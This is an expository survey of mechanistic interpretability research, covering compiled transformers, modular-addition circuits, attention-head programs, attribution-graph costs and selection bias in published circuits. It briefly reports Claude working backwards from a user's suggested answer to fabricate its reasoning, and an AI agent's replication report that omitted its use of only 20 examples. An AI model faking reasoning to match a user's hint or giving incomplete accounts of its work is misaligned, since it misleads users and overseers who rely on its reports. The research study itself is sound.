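*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights, so researchers know the right explanation in advance. One of the paper's programs outputs, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". Given (c, x, a), it returns (0, 1/2, 1/3). *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) uses a retrained version of this program's transformer, whose weights look more like those of an ordinary network. The retrained model has two layers, and the two components of its circuit fit in a role table.

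| Component | Job | Result for (c, x, a) |
|---|---|---|
| MLP layer 0 | Mark whether the current token is "x" | 0, 1, 0 |
| Head 1.2 | Average the marks at this position and all earlier ones | 0, 1/2, 1/3 |

If the MLP layer marks "x", swapping its output at an "x" for its output at a "c" should make the model act as if the "x" were a "c". Khan and colleagues' automated agent ran this test and measured normalized effects of about 0.97 in one direction and 0.99 in the other.

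The program behind the model is in RASP, a language whose operations roughly match the parts of a transformer. Slightly simplified, it reads:

```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line works on each position separately, like an MLP layer. `select` builds a grid that shows which positions each position may read from, like an attention pattern. Here, each position reads from itself and everything before it. `aggregate` averages the values that each position reads. For (c, x, a), the rows of the grid are (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). Averaging the marks (0, 1, 0) over those rows gives 0, 1/2 and 1/3.

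As an equation, the output at position $i$ is

$$f_i = \frac{1}{i}\sum_{j=1}^{i} [t_j = \text{x}]$$

where the bracket is 1 if token $j$ is "x" and 0 otherwise.

The equation gives the right output for every sequence, but it would be just as true of a model that kept updating its previous answer:

$$f_i = \frac{(i-1)\,f_{i-1} + [t_i = \text{x}]}{i}$$

In both the program and the role table, the averaging step reads the marks and not the earlier fractions, which rules out a model that updates its previous answer. A researcher could check this by overwriting the fraction at position 2. The output at position 3 should stay at 1/3, whereas it would change if the model updated its previous answer. Changing the mark at position 1 from 0 to 1 should change the whole output to (1, 1, 2/3).

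The program doesn't name any components, so it covers both the compiled model, which does the averaging in head 0 of its layer, and the retrained model, which does it in head 2. The role table covers only one of these models.

The algorithm also doesn't show how the model stores its values. Lindner and colleagues compressed the compiled model's residual stream from 14 dimensions to 6 with almost no loss of performance. They also compressed a sorting model, which stayed nearly perfect. However, its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. The compressed model seems to store each token's target position as a single number, while the original had a separate dimension for each position. The algorithm is still a fair summary of both models, but a researcher looking for the original encoding in the compressed model would not find it.

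Compiled models are unusually easy to describe as algorithms because, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out, their attention is all-or-nothing and they contain only the parts the program needs. There may be no short program that describes what a trained language model does.

### Choosing a form

The table compares six common forms. Many analyses combine several. For example, Wang and colleagues gave a procedure and a diagram for the whole IOI circuit, and an equation for how the position and name signals add up.

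| Form | What it predicts | What it leaves out | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure with head roles | Which step fails if a given head is damaged | How each head does its step, and how large the effects are | The heads have clear, separate jobs |
| Information-flow diagram | Which routes carry a change in the input | What happens to the information along the way | The routes are better established than the functions |
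| Program | The output and the intermediate values for any valid input | How the model stores those values, and its errors | A few exact steps cover all the inputs |
| Equation | The size of each output | The order of the steps and where they happen | The model works with continuous quantities |
| Collection of heuristics | Which inputs depend on which narrow rules | Any general rule behind them | Many components each respond to a limited pattern |
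| Causal graph of variables | The answer after swapping one variable's value | How the model computes each variable | The researcher can run interchange interventions |

A diagram commits the researcher to the fewest claims, so it is a sensible choice when the labels are still uncertain. For the running-fraction model, it would have arrows from the tokens to MLP layer 0, from that layer to head 1.2, and from the head to the output. It predicts that damage to the MLP layer will reach the output through the head, but it would look the same if the head counted the marks instead of averaging them. A causal graph would label the arrows' endpoints as variables, "is this token x?" and "fraction so far", so it would predict the (1, 1, 2/3) result above.

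### Modular addition as trigonometry

The best-known equation in the field comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The network learned from 30% of the possible pairs and eventually got nearly all the others right.

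For a frequency $w = 2\pi k/113$, where $k$ is a whole number, the algorithm has four steps.

1. The embedding turns each input into a point on a circle, $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$ and $(\cos wb, \sin wb)$.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the point for the sum, using $\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$ and the matching identity for the sine.
3. For each candidate answer $c$, the output weights compute $\cos w(a+b-c) = \cos w(a+b)\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\sin wc$.
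4. The model adds up the results for several frequencies, so that

$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right), \qquad k \in \{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\}$$

A 12-hour clock shows why the model needs more than one frequency. On this clock, nine plus five is two. With $k = 1$, the right answer scores 1 but its neighbour, three, scores $\cos 30° \approx 0.87$, so the two are hard to separate. With $k = 5$, three scores $\cos 150° \approx -0.87$. Adding the two frequencies gives 2 for the right answer, 0 for its neighbours and at most 1 for anything else. On the clock with 113 hours, a single frequency would give the second-best answer over 99.8% of the right answer's score.

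The fitted equation explained 95% of the variance in the logits. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the real logits with its output, the loss fell from $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$. The improvement alone is weak evidence about the mechanism, because any correct formula for modular addition would have a low loss.

The evidence from inside the network is much stronger. The matrix from the MLP neurons to the logits had almost exactly ten important directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The predicted function of $a+b$ explained 93–98% of the variance in the neurons' output along each direction. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss, while removing them raised it to 5.27, which is worse than guessing. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with simple trigonometric formulas raised the loss by only 3%.

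The equation leaves out the other 79 neurons and doesn't explain why this network learned these five frequencies. The number of frequencies varies between networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that one-layer transformers used three to eight, while earlier work found that networks with one MLP layer and no attention used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers. Changing the training settings could also produce a qualitatively different mechanism.

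A researcher can miss an equation by analysing the network in the wrong coordinates. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) gives this as the reason that networks trained on modular *multiplication* seemed to use every frequency at once, which looked like a messier algorithm. When the modulus is prime, every number except 0 is a power of one suitable base, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. With modulus 7 and base 3, for example, $2 \equiv 3^2$ and $6 \equiv 3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, which leaves a remainder of 5. When the numbers were arranged by exponent, the analysis showed that the network used only a few frequencies and that its algorithm was again addition on a circle.

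### Two accounts of group composition

Rotations around a clock are one example of a group, a set of operations in which doing one after another always gives a third. The ways of rearranging five cards are another. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks trained to combine such operations use a general version of the clock algorithm. Each operation $a$ gets a matrix $\rho(a)$, chosen so that $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$, and the score for answer $c$ is

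$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)$$

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The score is highest when $c = ab$. For rotations, the formula reduces to $2\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is the clock equation again.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) disagreed in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. They studied networks trained on rearrangements of five and six cards, and concluded that the networks don't multiply matrices but sort rearrangements into classes called cosets. One coset, for example, contains every rearrangement that moves card 1 to place 3. If $b$ moves card 1 to place 3, and $a$ moves whatever is in place 3 to place 2, then doing $b$ and then $a$ must put card 1 in place 2. Enough facts like this leave only one possible answer.

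Much of the original evidence fits both accounts. A function that depends only on where card 1 ends up can be written with the entries of just a few of these matrices, so a network that sorts rearrangements this way will also look as if it were built from matrices. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers have to look at how individual neurons combine $a$ and $b$.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) later argued in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both accounts were incomplete, and proposed an explanation that combines them. They used it to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of some trained networks without checking every input. They could not get useful bounds from either earlier explanation alone. Proving such bounds is a demanding test of a written algorithm because any vague step weakens the proof.

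### How language models add

Researchers have described ordinary addition in language models in three different forms.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) described how language models do arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics". In Llama-3-8B and other models, they found MLP neurons that respond to simple patterns, such as an operand or a result within a certain range, or a result with a certain remainder. Each neuron raises the logits of answers that fit its pattern, and the right answer gets the highest logit because it fits many patterns at once. Switching off the neurons whose patterns matched a problem lowered accuracy more than switching off the same number of other important neurons.

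Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, described addition geometrically. They studied three mid-sized models and found that each number lies on a helix combining a straight line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The models use the helices for $a$ and $b$ to produce the one for $a+b$, much as the clock algorithm does. They did not determine exactly how the neurons do this.

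Lindsey and colleagues' graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku adding numbers show two parallel paths, one for the approximate size of the sum and one for its exact last digit.

These descriptions conflict less than their titles suggest. The circle with period 10 holds the last digit, which a neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 could be reading. The straight line and the circle with period 100 hold the approximate size, which a neuron that responds to sums between 80 and 100 could be reading. The helix would then describe how the model stores numbers, the heuristics would describe what single neurons do with them, and the two paths would describe how the model divides the work.

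They do conflict if each is meant as the whole mechanism. In a purely trigonometric calculation, the later steps depend only on $a+b$, so 36 + 59 and 17 + 28 should reach a last digit of 5 in the same way. But the Haiku feature mentioned earlier responds to 6 plus 9 and not to 7 plus 8. That looks more like a lookup table, unless the feature is an artifact of the transcoder.

The existing results don't settle the question, because the studies used different models and divided them into different units. A useful test would be to disable the parts of one model that handle 6 + 9 and see whether accuracy on 7 + 8 drops equally. If it does, the two sums probably share a general calculation. If accuracy drops only on 6 + 9, a list of heuristics is the better description.

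### Attention heads as Python programs

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) tried to write a program for every attention head in four models. They recorded each head's attention on simple children's stories, gave a summary to a language model (mainly Claude Sonnet 4) and asked it for a Python function that predicts the attention pattern from the text alone. The language model could revise the function once, after seeing its best and worst predictions. The 1,664 programs cost about $150 in total.

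To score a program, they compared its predicted weights $\hat{A}$ with the real ones:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}$$

Hayes and colleagues matched each head with the best program in the library. For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads, this was a program written for another head, and the switch raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.61, where 1 is a perfect match. (Elsewhere the paper gives GPT-2's average as 69%.) Many heads are therefore similar enough to share a description, although searching a large library also makes it easier to find a good match by chance.

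A program can score well while missing the part of a head's attention that matters. The head in the earlier invented example put 0.9 of its attention weight on the first token but moved more information from a name. A program that always attends to the first token would score $0.9/1.1 \approx 0.82$ on that row and miss the name completely. The programs also predict only where a head attends, so each describes at most half of what the head does. What the head writes still comes from the network's own weights.

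Hayes and colleagues also ran the models with the programs' attention patterns in place of the real ones, starting with the highest-scoring heads. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose by 16% in the least affected model. Programs from the wrong category raised it far more. On question-answering tests, the models did about as well with 30–40% of their heads replaced, and the researchers conclude that the programs capture almost all of what those heads do.

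That conclusion is too strong. Deleting the heads had almost the same effect on these tests as replacing them with programs, until about half of GPT-2's heads, or a third of TinyLlama's, were gone. The researchers suspect that many of the first heads they replaced attend to the first token and contribute very little. If so, almost any harmless program would pass. Programs did better than deletion once the replacement reached heads that the tests depend on, which is the more convincing part of the result.

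### Training a model to be easier to read

All these researchers tried to describe models that had not been designed to be easy to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead trained small models on Python code while forcing almost all the weights to be zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. For the same performance on a set of simple tasks, the resulting circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models.

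One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early neuron detects either kind of mark, and another distinguishes double marks from single ones. A later head uses the first neuron's signal in its keys to find the opening mark and the second neuron's signal in its values to copy the type. This description is close to a program, and each line corresponds to a few weights that a person can inspect.

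Another circuit determines how many brackets to close at the end of a nested list. It estimates the depth by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the text so far, much like the running-fraction model. This average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the researchers predicted that the model would underestimate the depth of a long list, and it did. The simpler description "the model counts open brackets" would not have predicted this error.

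Sparse models take far more compute to train and run than ordinary models of similar ability, and the ones studied so far are small. A circuit found in a sparse model may also differ from the one an ordinary model uses for the same task.

### Small models that solve IOI differently

The same task can have very different solutions. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models only on a symbolic version of the IOI task. Each sequence has two different names, then one of them again, then a marker. At the marker, the model must output the name that occurred only once. There are six names and 60 possible sequences.

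A model with one layer and one head narrowed the answer down to the two names in the sequence but gave each a probability of about 0.5. With two heads in that layer and the same number of parameters, the model got every sequence right. One head attends to both of the opening names and adds them to the output. The other attends to the third name and to the opening name that isn't repeated, and its output mostly points towards the right name and away from the wrong one. If $u_{\text{right}}$ and $u_{\text{wrong}}$ are the directions for the two names, the heads together write roughly

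$$(u_{\text{right}} + u_{\text{wrong}}) + (u_{\text{right}} - u_{\text{wrong}}) = 2\,u_{\text{right}}$$

The wrong name cancels out. The real heads are less tidy than this, because the second one also adds some of the sum direction.

GPT-2 small solves IOI in a chain of steps across several layers. In the smaller model, both heads are in one layer, so neither can use the other's output. Someone who knew only that both models solve IOI could easily assume that the smaller model follows GPT-2 small's procedure, but it lacks most of those steps.

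A model with two layers and one head in each solved the task in yet another way, with its second head depending on the first. Removing the first layer's output from the second head's queries cut accuracy by about 100%. Removing it from the values cut accuracy by 93%, and removing it from the keys cut accuracy by 27%. The abstract of Adhikari's 2026 conference version describes this as working "primarily through query-key interactions", which understates the role of the values.

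Adhikari suggests that GPT-2's circuit may be more complicated because the model also has to do many other things. That is plausible, but the experiments don't test it, because the small models differ from GPT-2 in size, architecture and training data all at once. Training also used all 60 sequences, so none were left to test whether the two-head model had learned a general rule.

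## How long the analysis takes and how often it yields insight

The clearest figures for how long manual analysis takes come from Anthropic's March 2025 work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They are informal estimates by the people who built the method, and they cover attribution graphs, not circuits of attention heads.

### Hours per graph

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, says that understanding the circuits the method reveals takes "a few hours of human effort", even for a prompt of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues give more detail in the full paper.

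| What the analyst achieves | Reported time | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Spots the key mechanisms | Sometimes under ten minutes | A trained eye, and a prompt on which the method works |
| Has a clear overall picture | Usually 1–2 hours | A prompt on which the method works |
| Validates the explanation | Possibly more time, with no number given | None stated |
| Understands the circuits the method reveals | A few hours | A prompt of tens of words |

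The figures are consistent if the "few hours" include some validation, but Anthropic doesn't say what they include. They probably exclude time spent learning the graph-exploration software, which Lindsey and colleagues describe as fairly complex.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) cites Lindsey and colleagues for the claim that fully annotating a graph can take one to two researcher-hours. This figure is not a new measurement; it repeats their 2025 estimate without its conditions. The original estimate covers only successful analyses, and an analyst can have a clear overall picture without annotating the whole graph.

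Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues list better measurement as future work. They suggest timing researchers from when they first observe a new behaviour to when they have a correct, validated hypothesis. They also propose a benchmark of models deliberately trained to have hidden knowledge, so that researchers' answers can be checked against known ones, a check that Anthropic's estimates lack.

### One prompt in four

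Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged this themselves and say the figure is difficult to quantify precisely. They give it without saying how many prompts they tried or what they counted as "satisfying".

The success rate is estimated more precisely with more prompts. Five successes in 20 randomly chosen prompts would give a standard 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 49%, while 50 successes in 200 would give about 19% to 32%. The paper's prompts weren't a random sample, so even a large number of them wouldn't show how often the method works on prompts in general. Readers also can't recalculate the rate from the published graphs, because the graphs are of selected successes.

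A satisfying insight can also leave out something important. In one published case, Claude is asked to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user claims to have got 4 by hand. The graph shows the model working backwards from the user's answer by dividing 4 by 5, then giving the result, 0.8, as the cosine. Lindsey and colleagues supported this account by suppressing the features involved, and by changing the user's suggested answer, which consistently changed the answer the model reached. But they couldn't explain why the model used the hint, because the method doesn't trace why attention heads attend where they do. That is probably the more important question for someone who wants to know when a model will make up its reasoning.

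Lindsey and colleagues tried to pick their case studies before running validation experiments. The quarter counted as yielding insight may therefore include graphs whose explanations nobody had tested yet.

### Planning in half the poems

The same paper gives another rough fraction, which describes the model's behaviour rather than how often the analysis succeeds. To learn how Claude writes a rhyme, the researchers gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected it to improvise until the end of the line and only then look for a rhyming word.

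The graph showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before Claude began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, Claude wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they injected "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. Swapping the planned word for "green" at any other token had no effect on the final word. This is strong evidence that Claude planned ahead in this poem.

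Across the poems they investigated, they found features for a planned word in about half. They give two possible reasons for the other half: Claude may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack features for some planned words. If the analysts make no false identifications, then

$$\text{share found} = \text{share planned} \times \text{share of plans the transcoder captures}$$

A result of 50% depends on both how often Claude plans its rhymes and how often the transcoder captures those plans, so it doesn't show that Claude plans half its rhymes. That would follow only if the transcoder captured every plan. The result would also be 50% if Claude planned every poem and the transcoder captured half the plans, or if Claude planned 80% of its poems and the transcoder captured 62.5% of the plans.

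A researcher could investigate the remaining poems without the transcoder, for example by patching in the line-break residual stream from another poem with the same rhyme but a different last word. If Claude then ended its line with the other poem's word, the line break would hold more than the rhyme sound, although it might hold the other poem's topic rather than its planned word.

### An illustrative cost per insight

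The hours per graph and the success rate give a rough cost for each insight. Let $S$ be the hours spent on a successful graph, $F$ the hours spent on a failed one, and $p$ the share of graphs that succeed. There are $(1-p)/p$ failures for every success, so

$$\text{hours per success} = S + \frac{1-p}{p}\,F$$

If "a few hours" means three, one graph in four yields insight, and failures take as long as successes, each insight takes $3 + 3 \times 3 = 12$ hours on average. Nobody has measured this number, and it depends heavily on the assumptions. The table keeps successes at three hours and varies the success rate and the time spent on failures.

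| Hours on each failed graph | 1 in 10 succeed | 1 in 4 succeed | 1 in 2 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 30 | 12 | 6 |
| 6 | 57 | 21 | 9 |

The hours spent on failures are the least certain part, because the published estimates describe analyses that worked. If the key mechanism usually shows up within ten minutes, an analyst can give up after an hour without finding it and spend about six hours per success. But Lindsey and colleagues say only that key mechanisms *can* show up that fast. An analyst who has already labelled fifty features may be reluctant to stop, and then failures would take longer than successes.

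Validation adds to the total. If validating each promising graph takes four hours and one explanation in five fails, the 12 hours become $(12 + 4)/0.8 = 20$ hours for each explanation that passes.

The table also leaves out the work of getting started. Ameisen and colleagues say that training a cross-layer transcoder can take significant cost and effort, which researchers recover by using it many times. As an invented example, 400 hours of preparation would add ten hours to each insight if it led to 40 insights, but only one hour if it led to 400. Other researchers can avoid most of this preparation for small open models. When Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues wrote their review, users had already generated over 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, a public website that needs no setup. Far fewer of these graphs may have led to useful explanations, since generating one takes little effort.

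### What takes the time

Much of the work is deciding what to ignore. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* notes that graphs can contain thousands of nodes even for short prompts. Ameisen and colleagues' default pruning removes about nine in ten nodes but often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

Analysts use few of the features in a graph. In 15 graphs of Gemma-2-2B that Patel and colleagues examined, other researchers had manually grouped an average of 33.7 features into 6.6 supernodes. At the pruning threshold Patel and colleagues used for this comparison, a graph had about 585 features, so the annotators used roughly 6% of that number, though they may have started from a different threshold. If reading one feature's example passages takes a minute, 34 features take about half an hour and 585 take nearly ten hours. Experienced analysts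 probably save most of that time by knowing which features to skip.

Testing the explanation often requires more graphs. Swapping Texas for California in the Dallas prompt required a graph for a prompt about Oakland, and the "green" feature came from a separate poem. A second graph is presumably faster to analyze, since the analyst knows what to look for, but testing a claim about one prompt can still mean analyzing two. The analyst also has to tune the strength of the intervention. When Lindsey and colleagues tried replacing Texas with places that weren't US states, they sometimes had to inject the new features more strongly before the answer changed.

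Without a graph, a researcher has to guess a mechanism, design an experiment to test it, and start again if the guess is wrong. Five guesses that each take four hours to test add up to 20 hours. An attribution graph takes more time at the start but can correct a wrong guess early, as it did with the rhyme.

How much this saves depends on how hard the mechanisms are to guess. Lindsey and colleagues believe they wouldn't have guessed some of the mechanisms they found, but they call this a subjective view because they didn't preregister their hypotheses or run a blinded comparison. Their best example is the rhyming case, where they had a definite expectation and it was wrong.

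### Circuits of heads

The time spent analyzing the head-level circuits is harder to estimate. Two people wrote the docstring analysis and three wrote the greater-than paper, but an author list doesn't show how many hours anyone worked. Wang and colleagues ran out of time for several checks on the IOI circuit.

The notes for an interview with Arthur Conmy on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution describe ACDC as automating the most time-consuming aspects of the research, but don't include how long those aspects took. An ACDC run on the IOI task can take eight minutes, so most of the remaining effort is in interpretation, which ACDC doesn't do.

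We couldn't directly compare the hours spent on the IOI circuit with those spent on an attribution graph, even with good records of both, because the circuit covers a whole family of sentences and the graph covers only one prompt. At two hours a graph, an analyst would need 24 hours to read the graphs for all twelve of Ameisen and colleagues' "during" prompts, and would still have to combine them.

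### When an analysis is likely to succeed

An analysis is more likely to work if the transcoder represents the text well. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that in many cases there are too many error nodes to trace the important circuits. Such failures probably take up little of the analyst's time, because the analyst can see early that the paths end in error nodes.

Missing attention information could waste more of the analyst's time. In the cosine example, the graph looks sensible and passes its tests, and the analyst notices that something is missing only when asking why the model used the hint.

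It also helps to know roughly what to look for. Lindsey and colleagues had a clear guess about the cosine prompts before they began, and they warn that auditing a model without such a guess would be harder. A success rate from prompts like these may therefore overstate how often an open-ended search would succeed.

Short prompts are also easier to analyze. Anthropic says that both the method and the way people make sense of its results must improve before the method can handle the thousands of words in a modern model's chain of reasoning. If effort grew in proportion to length, a prompt a hundred times longer would take hundreds of hours. The increase might be much smaller if only a few positions in the prompt matter, but Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues list this as an open question.

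How often the analysis yields insight also depends on the model. According to the same review, the behaviours and mechanisms that researchers have found in small open models are often less exciting than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. An analyst may be able to read the graph easily and still find nothing worth reporting.

An open-ended search by Patel and colleagues gives some idea of the yield when prompts aren't chosen to study a particular mechanism. They made graphs of Gemma-2-2B completing 1,000 short Wikipedia snippets, after filtering out snippets with predictable or uninformative next words. One language model annotated the graphs and another rated how interesting they were. The researchers reviewed ten graphs and found two interesting.

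The ten graphs were selected from 1,000 by an automatic rating, so two in ten isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's one in four. Two in 1,000 would be too pessimistic, since the rating may have missed interesting graphs among the other 990. The two graphs are also only starting points. In one, Gemma completes "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features related to rivers are active although the prompt doesn't mention water. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", and they suggest that it was planning ahead. But many places called North Fork are rivers, so the features might only reflect what the next word usually refers to. A reasonable first test would be to suppress the features at that one position and check whether the model still names a river.

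## Failed analyses and the selection of published circuits

Patel and colleagues said how many graphs they reviewed, so readers know that eight of the ten weren't interesting. Circuit papers more often describe an analysis that worked without saying how many others the researchers tried. Even if every published circuit were correct, the literature would still give a misleading idea of how often people can explain what a model does.

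### Where selection enters

Researchers tend to choose behaviours they expect to understand. Wang and colleagues chose the IOI task because it is "linguistically meaningful and admits an interpretable algorithm". That was a sensible place to start, but it makes IOI a poor guide to behaviours for which nobody can write an algorithm in advance, such as recognising sarcasm.

Heimersheim and Janiak searched more widely. They scanned a dataset of code for examples where a four-layer model did much better than a similar three-layer one, and docstrings were the clearest example they found. They don't say how many other candidates they considered. Their search could also mislead readers into thinking the task needs four layers. The circuit seems to need only three steps from head to head, and they later found that three-layer models with MLP layers can do the task. They now think it was a coincidence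 that only the four-layer model had learned it.

Researchers also tend to return to well-known circuits. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* tested cross-layer transcoders on the greater-than task because its circuit was already well described. This is a reasonable way to check a new method, but it means that researchers test many methods on the same few behaviours. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* compares automated explanations with six published circuit analyses. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, had an AI agent replicate ten published results. Both sets include IOI, greater-than and acronym completion. Such tests show how well a method does only on behaviours that someone had already managed to explain.

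The choice of prompts narrows the result further. Wang and colleagues used 15 templates and single-token names to make controlled comparisons possible, and readers can allow for this restriction because it was reported. An unreported restriction is more of a problem. In one of the replications that Bai and colleagues examined, the agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between an acronym circuit's logits and the model's. It didn't mention that it had used only the first 20 examples, and the whole dataset gave 0.72. Using the smaller sample happened to make the circuit look slightly worse, but a reader of the report couldn't have known that.

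Researchers have many more chances to select results when they label heads. Someone who searches all 144 heads of GPT-2 small for a certain attention pattern will probably find some that fit. If each irrelevant head had a 2% chance of seeming to fit, about three would do so by accident.

Researchers make the last selection when they write up the work. Heimersheim and Janiak ran nearly all their patching experiments in both directions, then picked the plots that contained all the information. Lindsey and colleagues describe their diagrams as "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications" and their highlighted examples as "success cases". They also published the interactive graphs, so readers can check what a diagram leaves out, but only for the chosen prompts.

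Researchers do publish some failures, mostly as remarks in papers about successes. Lindsey and colleagues say they couldn't satisfactorily describe the mechanism in many other cases. Heimersheim and Janiak say they left several leads unexplored. These remarks are useful, but they provide little information about analyses that researchers abandoned early.

### Ten attempts and one success

Suppose a group tries to explain ten behaviours, and each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$. The probability of at least one success is

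$$1 - (1-p)^{10}$$

If the success rate $p$ is 0.25, close to the share of prompts on which Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight, the group's chance of at least one publishable result in ten attempts is $1 - 0.75^{10} \approx 0.94$. That chance would still be good if $p$ were much lower.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | At least one success in ten | Exactly one success in ten |
|---|---|---|
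| 5% | 40% | 32% |
| 10% | 65% | 39% |
| 25% | 94% | 19% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 1% |

If a paper describes one success and doesn't mention other attempts, the reader can use only the middle column. Such a paper is almost equally likely whether the success rate is 25% or 50%. If the group reports that exactly one of its ten attempts succeeded, the reader can use the last column, where that result is about 19 times as likely at a rate of 25% as at 50%. The reader therefore learns much more about the rate from the nine failures than from the success.

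Real attempts aren't independent, since ten graphs made with the same transcoder may all fail for the same reason. If all ten always succeeded or failed together, the chance of at least one success would be only 25%. Researchers also get better at choosing behaviours as they go. The 94% is therefore only an illustration, but even a more realistic calculation wouldn't let readers infer the success rate from a single success.

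### Published labels that fit only some cases

Even when a circuit is real, the labels on its components may describe their clearest behaviour rather than their usual behaviour. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* reports two examples, found when an automated agent's conclusions differed from published explanations.

A 2024 analysis of the IOI task in Pythia-160M by Tigges and colleagues labelled head 2.6 a previous-token head. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this pattern, so the researchers tested the head on 150 examples from the Pile, a large collection of general text. The head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them.

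With 150 examples, the 95% confidence interval is about 34% to 50%. This is far above chance, since a head that attended most to a random one of 50 earlier tokens would land on the previous token only 2% of the time. The label therefore overstates a real tendency. The head might be more consistent on IOI prompts than on general text. This would be worth measuring, because it is the only previous-token head in the 14-head circuit and the explanation of the induction heads depends on it.

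The other example is an entity-tracking task for Llama-7B. A typical prompt lists the contents of several boxes, such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ends with "Box F contains the". The published analysis labels 40 heads as value fetchers, which attend to the right object and copy it. The researchers tested these heads on 500 examples. They measured:

- how often the head attended most strongly to the correct object;
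- how often the logit lens showed a wrong object from the prompt as the head's top prediction;
- how often patching the head from a different prompt raised the correct object's probability by at least 1%, which would suggest that the head had been suppressing the answer.

Some of the heads didn't behave like value fetchers. For each test, the researchers highlighted the ten heads that fitted the label worst. This is a good way to find heads to re-examine, but it doesn't show how many labels are wrong, because ten of any 40 heads will rank lowest even if all 40 fit the label well.

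The same paper includes a broader test of whether heads with the same label really do the same thing. If they do, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. For each pair of heads, the researchers swapped the query-key weights and, separately, the output-value weights, and averaged the two changes to get a distance between the heads. They then calculated a silhouette score for each head:

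$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

Here $a$ is the head's average distance from the other heads in its group, and $b$ is its average distance from the heads in the nearest other group. A score near 1 means the head clearly belongs with its group, and a score near 0 means it is about as close to another group. The table gives the average scores.

| Circuit | Published groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|
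| IOI in GPT-2 small | 0.21 | −0.28 |
| IOI in Pythia-160M | 0.10 | −0.24 |
| Acronyms | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Colours of objects | 0.02 | −0.28 |
| Entity tracking | 0.17 | −0.24 |

The published groups score higher than random ones in every circuit, so they aren't arbitrary. But the scores are low, and in the circuit for recalling an object's colour the groups hardly separate. These results are weaker evidence against the labels than a direct test of what a head attends to, because two heads in different layers might do the same job but read the information in different formats. Swapping their weights would then break both.

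### Audits that rerun the code

Reviewers usually judge the story in a paper and rarely have time to run its code, so Bai and colleagues built an automated evaluator on Claude Code, a coding agent. The evaluator compares a paper's claims with its code and results, reruns the experiments, and tests whether the findings carry over to new models or data.

The evaluation covered 30 pieces of interpretability research. Ten were repositories written by people, ten were an AI agent's replications of published work, and ten were the agent's investigations of open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. The evaluator ran three times, marking each checklist item as a pass or a fail, and an item passed overall only if it passed in all three runs.

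Over 90% of the 30 repositories had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure, such as a conclusion that didn't match the results. An agent produced two thirds of the sample, so these percentages don't apply to published papers. But at least 28 of the 30 had a reproducibility failure, so at least eight of the ten human-written repositories did.

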